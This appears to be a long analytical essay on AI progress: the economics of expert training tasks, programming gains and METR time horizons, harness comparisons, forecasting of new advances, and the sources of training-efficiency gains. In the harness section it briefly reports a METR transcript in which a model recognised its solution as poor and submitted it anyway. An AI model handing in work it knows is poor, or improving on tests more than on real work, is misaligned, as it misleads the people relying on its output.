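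Total spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, later reported in the same publication that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make large general-purpose models. The revenue figure covers all of Mercor's work, including expert grading. Gold cites a broader estimate from an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who valued the expert-training industry at $17 billion or more.

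The type of work has also changed. In early 2026, more than half of the training work at Scale AI, another large supplier, involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. A Scale AI manager gave these figures to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*.

Computing power still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. But a cheaper input can still be the bottleneck, and several of their interviewees described this happening. They said it was fairly easy to find experts but hard to motivate them, check their work and make sure they didn't hand it to a language model. One founder said the only limit on his company's revenue was how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality.

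### Programming, late 2024 to 2026

Programming is the main example supporting the targeted-work view. According to Newport, AI companies improved their models until 2024 mainly by extending pre-training. When the returns disappointed them, they looked for narrower fields with plenty of clear right and wrong answers, and programming stood out. Language models had been good at producing code from the start because code is highly structured text, but they were inconsistent, and users struggled to get exactly the code they needed.

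OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Newport says that reasoning models produced better plans, and that further training on working code led to longer and more coherent programs. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers of tasks for this training spend huge amounts on companies' code repositories, which contain old bugs along with the engineers' fixes. A developer can give the model the code from before a fix and test whether it fixes the bug. Later training environments were closer to an engineer's daily work, with a code editor, a project tracker and the code-sharing site GitHub.

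The figures on METR's chart rose over the same period, from just over two hours for GPT-5, added in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. Newport says professional programmers adopted coding agents in late 2025 and early 2026.

The timing fits the view, but programming also had advantages that did not come from these efforts. Models could learn from a great deal of existing code, much of it with tests. The people building them were programmers and could recognise good work. Customers were willing to pay. Barber and Denain note that coding tasks are also relatively cheap to set up. With all these advantages, models would probably have improved early at programming even if the general-input view were right.

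Scores from automatic tests are also an imperfect measure of a model's work. Some programs that pass the same tests are much better designed than others, and the tests themselves can be faulty. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software, after it found substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked. Models can therefore improve faster at what the tests measure than at the work a customer wants.

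### Using a computer by sight

Models have been much weaker at operating ordinary software through the screen, as METR's time-horizon estimates show. Ng wrote at the end of 2025 that a model pre-trained on the whole public web still struggled to use simple websites reliably.

Old bugs give developers a large stock of ready-made tasks, but here someone has to build a copy of each website or program. This is routine but slow software engineering, and AI companies have outsourced much of it, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Kantrowitz explains that to teach a model to use banking websites, trainers map out almost every step a customer might take. Some website owners also resist AI agents. Amazon has blocked most of them from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool.

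A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging program, can cost around $300,000. But one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the simple copy costs $100 per task and the faithful one $1,500, which is within or below the usual price range for a single task. Quality is a more serious problem than price. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have an AI model write the copy, don't check the code properly, and end up with a buggy website that is useless for training.

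The same problem is worse in robotics. Patel notes that people can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. The robots' software can't learn as easily, so developers have to go into a thousand homes to collect examples of how to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

These cases fit Newport's picture of separate tributaries, each with its own obstacles. But METR compared time horizons in several fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. Computer use could therefore be years behind programming while its time horizon doubles at a similar rate.

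### Newport's claim about harnesses

Newport calls the coding harness "the story of the exponential leap" on METR's chart. Part of his evidence is the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which the company accidentally leaked. The code contained a lot of hand-written logic, including pattern matching and giant if-then statements. He compares this logic to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. He also says that METR tests each model with the best harness it can find.

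METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains that METR has made most of its measurements with two general harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe, though it could also use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. ReAct is a very simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe adds a planning step, generates several possible actions and carries out the one with the highest rating. METR hasn't tuned either harness specifically for any company's models.

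The author of the METR post compared them directly with the commercial tools:

| Model | METR's harness | Commercial harness | How often the commercial harness came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The last column comes from bootstrapping, a method that draws many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the time horizon for each one. A figure near 50% means neither harness had an advantage. Codex did worse than Triframe in most samples, but the difference was not statistically significant.

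Raising Claude Code's token allowance from 8 million to 32 million, in case it needed more, barely changed the time horizon. The transcripts contained some odd mistakes. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, only then identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. Companies design these tools for programmers who check in on the work, while METR's tests run without anyone present.

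This evidence is hard to reconcile with Newport's claim, at least up to Claude Opus 4.5. By then Anthropic had been developing Claude Code for months, and METR had first tried it in April 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7. If Claude Code's hand-written rules had caused much of the rise, replacing it with a simple loop should have shortened the horizon. The test didn't include Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview, the two models behind the leap Newport describes. METR's author thought the difference probably wasn't huge for other recent models, but that is only an expectation. The wrappers used to run the commercial tools were also still rough.

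The size of the leap is uncertain too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticises METR for having too few long tasks. A reply, apparently from METR's staff, accepts this and agrees that Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately.

If harnesses explain little of the rise, most of it came from the models themselves. Post-training for programming is an obvious candidate, and it is the other half of Newport's explanation. ChinaTalk attributes every gain within a model generation to post-training, including those from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.2 shows that this is not always true. Even when gains do come from post-training, the cause could be better training environments or more computing power spent on the same environments.

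### What the view predicts

The targeted-work view makes three predictions:

- Progress will be uneven, with large gains where developers concentrate and small ones elsewhere.
- It will be fastest where a program can check success automatically.
- Progress in one field will be a poor guide to progress in another.

The first should apply to companies as well as fields. Chetan Rane, the Scale AI manager, told Kantrowitz that models were diverging more than they had been a year earlier, because some companies were concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer uses. Rane also said reinforcement learning generalises to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations".

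Uneven progress doesn't count strongly against the general-input view, because Moravec's flood also covers the lowlands before the peaks. The second prediction has a similar weakness, since automatic checks make it easier to turn computing power into practice. The third separates the views more clearly. The similar growth rates that METR found across fields count against its strongest form but don't refute it, because developers were working on many of those fields at the same time. A better test would be a field that developers had left alone. The targeted-work view predicts little improvement there, while the general-input view predicts improvement along with the rest.

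## The case that steady trends are made of separate advances

On the successive-advances view, the history of AI can be accurately described as both a list of inventions and a smooth upward curve, because each new invention brings further gains as those from the previous one level off. Someone who holds this view can agree with Ng and Lambert that gains take work on particular problems and still project the curve forward, as long as they expect the inventions to keep coming.

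In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models:

- 1950s: neural networks, programs made of simple connected units, with connections that grow stronger or weaker during training
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, which stacks these units in layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, which made networks with many layers practical to train
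- 2017: the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier one
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned text predictors into chatbots by training them on people's preferences between answers
- 2024: reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1

The gaps between successive entries on the list are 43, seven, five and two years. The shrinking gaps may not reflect acceleration, because people who draw up such lists tend to include more of the recent steps, when even the minor ones are still remembered.

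### Researchers who expect to need new ideas

Ilya Sutskever cofounded OpenAI, left in 2024 and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (25 November 2025) that AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, then an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025, and was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since they knew that putting more data and computing power into pre-training would get them something. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thought the more basic problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

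He soon qualified this. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he said on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. He also told Patel that his periods are approximate. Chatbots and reasoning models date from his age of scaling.

Sutskever plans to find the idea first and then scale it. In July 2026 the chip company NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would help SSI increase its computing power tenfold. Sutskever said in the announcement that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". SSI keeps that research secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it is the missing idea.

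Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Big Technology in January 2026 that existing techniques still had plenty of room to improve, but that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of long texts, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He left open whether scaling alone could supply them. In CMSWire's version of the interview, he said that, if pushed, he would side with those who expect to need new innovations.

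According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* reports a shorter estimate from an interview with Semafor, but it is a second-hand summary. With either estimate, he can expect AGI fairly soon and still think it will require breakthroughs.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong foundation. In 2023 talks, he argued that their errors compound. If a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and can't recover, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an error and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. This argument has held up poorly, because reasoning models now write very long answers and often correct their own mistakes. LeCun also objects more broadly that text is a poor source of knowledge about the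 physical world. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed systems that predict what will happen next in an abstract summary of a scene, without predicting every word or pixel.

Longer answers don't refute the broader objection, which LeCun still holds. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that his new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build systems that understand the physical world. Two months later, Alexander still counted him among those who think the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be a language model.

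Karpathy puts less weight on any single breakthrough. In 2022 he rebuilt a network that LeCun's team had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits, then applied training methods developed over the following 33 years. These methods cut its error rate by about 60%. Reducing it much further also required more data and computing power. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said more generally that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together. He expected AGI to take about a decade.

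These four disagree about how much is missing, but all expect some future gains to come from ideas that nobody has made work yet. Anyone who also expects the trend to stay smooth has to explain how occasional inventions could produce a steady curve.

### How inventions add up

Suppose every invention improves performance by a factor of 1.25 in its first year, 2 in its second and 1.25 in its third, and then stops helping. A new invention arrives each year, so in any year there is one in each stage, and total performance grows by a factor of 1.25 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.125. The overall trend is perfectly exponential, although every invention behind it levels off within three years. (The forecasting model of Ge, Bastani and Bastani also multiplies S-curves together.)

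If the inventions stop, performance still grows by a factor of 2.5 in the first year, because the last two inventions are still improving it. It grows by a factor of 1.25 in the second year and not at all in the third. So steady growth is weak evidence that another invention is coming, since most of this year's growth comes from earlier ideas.

This example simply assumes that inventions arrive on schedule. McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik (2011), in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*, derive a smooth trend from trial and error instead. They model a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also affects others, as a more powerful engine may need a stronger frame. The process goes like this:

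1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component it affects.
3. Keep the new design if those components now cost less in total. Otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat.

Early attempts often succeed, because a poor design is easy to beat. Later ones usually fail. Suppose each change affects three components, counting the one picked, and every new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. Once costs are low, halving them again makes the next success eight times less likely, since three random draws now have to fit under a total half as large, and ½ × ½ × ½ is one eighth. Each halving therefore takes about eight times as many attempts as the one before. In general,

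$$\text{cost} \propto m^{-1/d}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts so far and $d$ is the number of components that each change affects. With $d = 3$, cost falls with the cube root of the number of attempts. If performance means what a buyer gets per dollar, it rises with the cube root.

The average over many attempts is predictable, even though no single attempt is. But performance grows exponentially over time only if the number of attempts does too. If attempts triple each year, performance grows by a factor of $3^{1/3}$, or about 1.44, each year and doubles about every 23 months. An observer who saw only the curve might mistake this steady doubling for a property of the technology.

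The table shows what happens if the number of attempts per year then stays constant. One unit is the number of attempts made in the last year of growth.

| Year | Total attempts so far | Gain in performance that year |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 1.5 | 44% |
| 1 year later | 2.5 | 19% |
| 2 years later | 3.5 | 12% |
| 5 years later | 6.5 | 6% |
| 10 years later | 11.5 | 3% |

In this example, people make as many attempts every year as they did at the peak, but performance only doubles over the ten years. If attempts had kept tripling, performance would have grown 39-fold.

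Both sides of the dispute can find support in this model. The trend depends on the total number of attempts, which a company can increase with money, researchers and computing power, but each attempt aims to improve something specific. The model assumes a blind search, whereas engineers learn where to look, so real progress could be faster than the formula implies.

Progress isn't always smooth in the model either. If some components are much more entangled than others, a few of them become bottlenecks for the whole technology. When there are only a few bottlenecks, long standstills alternate with sudden jumps. This bears on the disagreement between Karpathy and Hassabis. If progress depends on many parts, as Karpathy thinks, the trend can stay steady while each part improves on its own schedule. If it comes to depend on one or two breakthroughs, there may be no other advances to keep the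 trend steady, and we should expect slower progress until somebody finds them.

### Skills learned one at a time

A scaling law could also hide separate steps within the training of a single model. Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list, and the network either has it or doesn't.

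The smooth curve follows from two assumptions. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and usefulness falls off as a power law, so a few skills help with many tokens while most help with very few. Suppose the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. If every missing skill adds error in proportion to how often it is needed, a network with the top 10 skills has 5.8% of its original avoidable error left. With 100 skills it has 0.6% left, and with 1,000 skills 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in skills cuts the remaining error by about a factor of ten.

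Real language models improve much more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues published an exponent of 0.34, which means that multiplying the number of parameters by ten removes only about 54% of the error that comes from having too few. The quantization model fits this slower improvement if the usefulness of skills falls off more slowly, so that the rare skills matter more in total.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of many small, separate tasks. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, but the average error followed a power law. They then looked at real language models of different sizes. The error dropped suddenly on some tokens once models were large enough and fell gradually on others, which could mean that several skills contribute to the same prediction. To find the skills, they grouped tokens that would change a model in similar ways if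 it were trained on them, and the frequencies of these groups roughly followed the expected power law. They call this last finding tentative, and the groups do depend on the method used to form them.

If the model is right, a larger network learns the next skills in the queue without anyone choosing them, as the general-input view predicts. But the order of the queue depends on the training data. A developer who adds thousands of examples of a rare skill makes it common, so the network learns it sooner. Targeted data and general scale would then be two ways to get the same skill, but adding data would provide that one skill at low cost, while scaling up far enough to reach it would also bring every skill ahead of it in the queue.

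### Chips and aircraft

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a steady trend made of separate advances. Its pace was not fixed, since Gordon Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two in 1975. Chipmakers then kept close to that pace for decades by replacing one technique with another. Copper wiring replaced aluminium in the late 1990s. In the early 2010s, transistors with a raised fin replaced flat ones, which leaked too much current at small sizes. Around 2019, manufacturers began printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, after decades of work on the light source and mirrors.

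The industry also planned for the trend. From the early 1990s, American chipmakers published a roadmap, which later became international. It set out what every manufacturing step would have to achieve for each generation of chips up to 15 years ahead, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Makers of lenses, chemicals and machines could see which problems they had to solve and by when. Moore's law was therefore partly a schedule that companies worked to, and some of its regularity came from their coordination.

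*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated how much research it took to keep chip density doubling at a steady rate. It calculated research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. If companies had kept their research staff at its 1971 size, growth in chip density would probably have slowed long ago.

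The comparison also shows how much the cube-root example depends on its exponent. In that example, tripling the number of attempts produced a 44% gain. In chips, about 7% more effort each year accompanied a gain of about 41% in density. Nobody has a reliable figure of this kind for AI inventions, so we don't know how fast effort has to grow to keep the trend going.

Even for chips, whether the trend continued depends on the measure. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, but transistor density kept doubling.

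The airspeed record had a similar history until the 1970s. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a succession of three or four technologies, from propellers to jets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. He says the last one reached about 3,500 km/h, and there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, set the current record in 1976.

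Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had already flown at about twice that speed in 1967, but it had to be launched from a bomber, so it doesn't count for the same record. An engineer in 1976 could have named a faster technology, and governments went on paying for research. The United States began funding the X-30, a planned piloted aircraft, in the 1980s but cancelled it before it flew. An unmanned American aircraft, the X-43A, reached nearly ten times the speed of sound in 2004. But no faster piloted jet ever flew. The record is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a technological trend is inevitable, and it shows that a new idea needs sponsors who will keep paying until it works.

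Many investors are currently funding AI. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI research laboratories, which together raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Some of them want to replace the current approach. Flapping Airplanes, which Ámbito says has just raised $1 billion without a product on sale, is looking for ways to train and run models with less data and computing power. Investors are funding the search for new methods, but they could lose patience before anyone finds one.

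### How long until the next advance?

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the common conclusion that AGI must be far away if LeCun is right that it needs something as new as the transformer was. The argument uses Lindy's rule, the rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has already lasted.

He explains the intuition with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. You would be very surprised to see the first erupt in the next hour, but not the second. When you know nothing else, the time since the last event is your only clue to the time scale.

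The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the reasoning in 1993. Assume that you arrive at a random moment in the wait between two events. You are then equally likely to be at any point in it. There is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, in which case the time still to come is longer than the time already gone. If $T$ is the time already gone, the chance that the wait goes on for more than another $x$ years is

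$$P(\text{more than } x) = \frac{T}{T + x}$$

Setting this to one half gives $x = T$, which is Lindy's rule. Setting it to three quarters gives $x = T/3$, and there is a 25% chance that the end comes sooner than that.

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning:

| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
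|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

His figures are correct. He gives a 25% chance of such an advance within three to five years, about as soon as people who think language models are enough expect AGI. (The formula also reproduces a figure in his earlier essay. If AI's rapid improvement has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within two more is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.)

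The rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years (left-hand column) and the same chance of waiting more than 27 (right-hand column). These odds are enough to refute anyone who is sure that AGI is remote because it needs a new idea, but they don't justify being sure that it's near. If AGI needs two such advances in a row, as Hassabis thinks possible, the chance of having both within three years is lower than 25%.

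The answer also depends on which past event we count from. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 gives a median wait of only two years for an advance of that size. Alexander sensibly picks a starting event to match the size of advance that sceptics say is needed. But the rule can't determine whether the missing advance is as big as the transformer or as big as reasoning models, so somebody still has to judge that.

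A deeper objection is that Lindy's rule assumes the forecaster doesn't know what causes advances. Alexander recommends it in the earlier essay only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have put the chance of the next landmark within a year at about 2%. By Alexander's dates, that landmark came the following year. A forecaster who knew that graphics processors were getting cheaper and that large collections of labelled photographs were on the way could have made a better estimate.

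Alexander does give some causes. He grants that each advance may be harder to find than the last, but says that growing numbers of researchers usually make up for it, which keeps the time between advances about constant. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule implies, and calls the rule "a useful upper bound". Calling it an upper bound goes too far, because the wait could easily exceed the rule's estimate if AI funding levelled off. Work by Bloom and colleagues supports his claim that more researchers can offset the rising difficulty, but in their account the pace holds only while the number of researchers keeps growing.

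### Whether the trend would pick up where it left off

Alexander's second argument is that new inventions have allowed scaling to continue when an old method could no longer turn scale into results. As long as language models improve with scale, the leading companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives. If scaling them stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the companies try the proposals they already have, after which the trend resumes at the same rate. Someone who extrapolates from language models could then be right about the pace of progress even if later advances come from a different method.

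The delay might be short, because testing a new idea can take little computing power. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet used two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building up scale, which companies now have.

Patel doubted that small tests are enough. Researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and a laboratory with 50 promising ideas can't tell from small tests which one will do that. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others.

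The other weak point is the supply of proposals. Sutskever complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone did the same thing and there were now more companies than ideas. If he is right, the leading companies may have fewer alternatives in reserve than Alexander supposes. The new laboratories have begun to correct this, but they have had only about two years.

Continual learning is a good case to check because Hassabis and Sutskever both consider it important and researchers have worked on it for decades. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains the problem. A developer freezes a model's parameters before release, so the model can't learn from its work afterwards. Further training on something new tends to overwrite what the model knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies get around this by storing notes for the model to look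 up, letting it read very long texts at once, or training a small set of extra parameters on top of the frozen ones. The last method works for small updates but not for a large new skill.

Researchers have also proposed real solutions. In November 2025 Google published Nested Learning, a design in which some layers of a network update quickly to take in new information while others change slowly to protect the old. A test model called HOPE beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the tests didn't measure whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead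 author, also doubted that it was enough.

Estimates of how much work remains vary widely. Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed. Lambert thinks scaling current systems will eventually produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn, without a separate invention.

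For now, commercial incentives may be holding back models that learn on the job. A reader commented on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, that each customer would end up with its own version of such a model and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. That is hardly worthwhile while new models come out every few months. It would be much more worthwhile if ordinary releases stopped improving, which is when Alexander expects companies to look for alternatives.

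## Where the gains in training efficiency came from

Developers can reach a given result with far less computing power than they needed a few years ago. This gain could have come from many small fixes, a few large inventions, or the growth of computing power, and which explanation is right affects all three views.

Researchers measure improvements in training efficiency as compute-equivalent gain, which is the computing power an old method needs to reach some result divided by what a new method needs to reach the same result. If the old method needs 100 units to reach a certain prediction error and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. The gain can depend on the size of the training run. Reaching a much lower error might take 10,000 units with the old method and 1,000 with the new one, so the gain would be 10 even though the new method hasn't changed.

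Amodei calls these gains compute multipliers. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes (2026) quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he wrote that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. He guessed that together they gave roughly a fourfold gain each year.

Earlier estimates of efficiency gains were also high. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, with 44 times less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023. They fitted the scaling-law formula to these results, assuming that better methods made each parameter and each training token more effective by a fixed percentage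 every year. In the best fit, the computing power needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in computing power had improved performance more than better methods had.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated that this estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, and tried to identify which inventions produced it.

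### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach's team trained small Transformers, changing one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same error. The components included the way the network marks each token's position, the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 2. Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments made hardly any difference.

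The team also measured the total gain in training efficiency from an LSTM (long short-term memory network) to a modern Transformer. An LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold. Some improvements evidently overlap, so a company that multiplies its compute multipliers together will probably overstate its progress.

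Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested:

- 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token
- about 3 for better data
- about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens

This brings the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small to explain the gain of 22,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

The experiments used tiny models, so the missing gain might appear only in larger ones. To check, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each type:

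$$L - E = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

As before, $L$ is the prediction error, $E$ is its floor (here 1.9), $C$ is the computing power and $A$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers therefore made error fall much faster as computing power grew, while the newer components made little further difference to that rate.

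To match an older Transformer trained with computing power $C$, an LSTM needs computing power proportional to $C^{0.089/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.33}$. Dividing by $C$ gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to $C^{0.33}$, so the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time its computing power grows tenfold. The modern Transformer's measured advantage also grew as error fell. It needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to get within 3.4 of the error floor, and 29 times less to get within 2.5.

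A second change, in how developers divide computing power between model size and data, also matters more at scale. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra computing power on a larger model. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the computing power would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann's team recommended an equal split, which multiplies both by about 3.2. The older rule did little harm in small runs but wasted more and more computing power as runs grew.

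The table gives the team's estimates for a typical 2023 budget. Gains multiply, so their shares add up only in logarithms.

| Change | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. Over the same period, the computing power used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 each year. So efficiency relative to an LSTM would have kept rising even if nobody had invented anything after the Transformer.

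Whether measured training efficiency improves at all can depend on the model used for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency would improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stay constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

These totals are less certain than the table suggests. The models had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the analysis involves "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of computing power. Gundlach's team found that the total falls from 3,360 to 485 if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years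 tuning them as they spent on Transformers. The team ran no experiments on datasets, and its analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. The analysis is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not of how large that advantage has become.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Small fixes look much more important in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a particular model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, roughly as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. It has to reach a prediction error of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants publish their code, so each can build on the last record.

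Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 speed records for training a language model, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026). That is a 31-fold speed-up, but the average record was less than 5% faster than the one before. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early improvements. Better-tuned training and a newer way of marking token positions cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and a new optimiser called Muon cut it to 24.9. Later, just upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut it from 13.1 minutes to 12.

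METR used Claude Code to sort the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. Contestants also took most of the ideas from elsewhere. Techniques they imported directly made training 6.7 times faster, those they adapted 3.0 times, and those they invented 1.6 times. This sorting is subjective, and the records don't show how many ideas failed.

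Progress was also uneven. The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes.

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is a factor of about 6.5 a year. But the contest began with a recipe close to GPT-2's, and the early contestants were catching up with research published since 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) therefore spreads the gain over seven years, which gives a factor of about 1.6 a year.

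He found no change in the contest that clearly becomes more valuable with scale. The same techniques brought similar but slightly smaller gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is compatible with his team's earlier results, because a contest with a fixed model size can't reveal inventions that only help much larger models. However, the contest suggests that the team's tests missed some small fixes. At a steady 1.6-fold gain per year, it implies a gain of about 6.8-fold from 2019 to 2023, while the component tests predict 2.85-fold for those years. Some of the difference may come from tricks that only help in this contest. Other tricks are useful elsewhere. For example, the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon.

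### Better data

The speedrun also keeps the training text fixed, so it can't measure gains from better data, which some researchers consider the most important. Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that people credit algorithms with gains that mostly come from better data. He also saw signs that new algorithms, including Muon and the methods behind reinforcement learning, were starting to contribute more.

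Patel and Han tested the claim in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose a representative public training recipe and dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. Because prediction errors depend on the text, they instead compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data brought a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and newer recipes brought a gain of 3.7.

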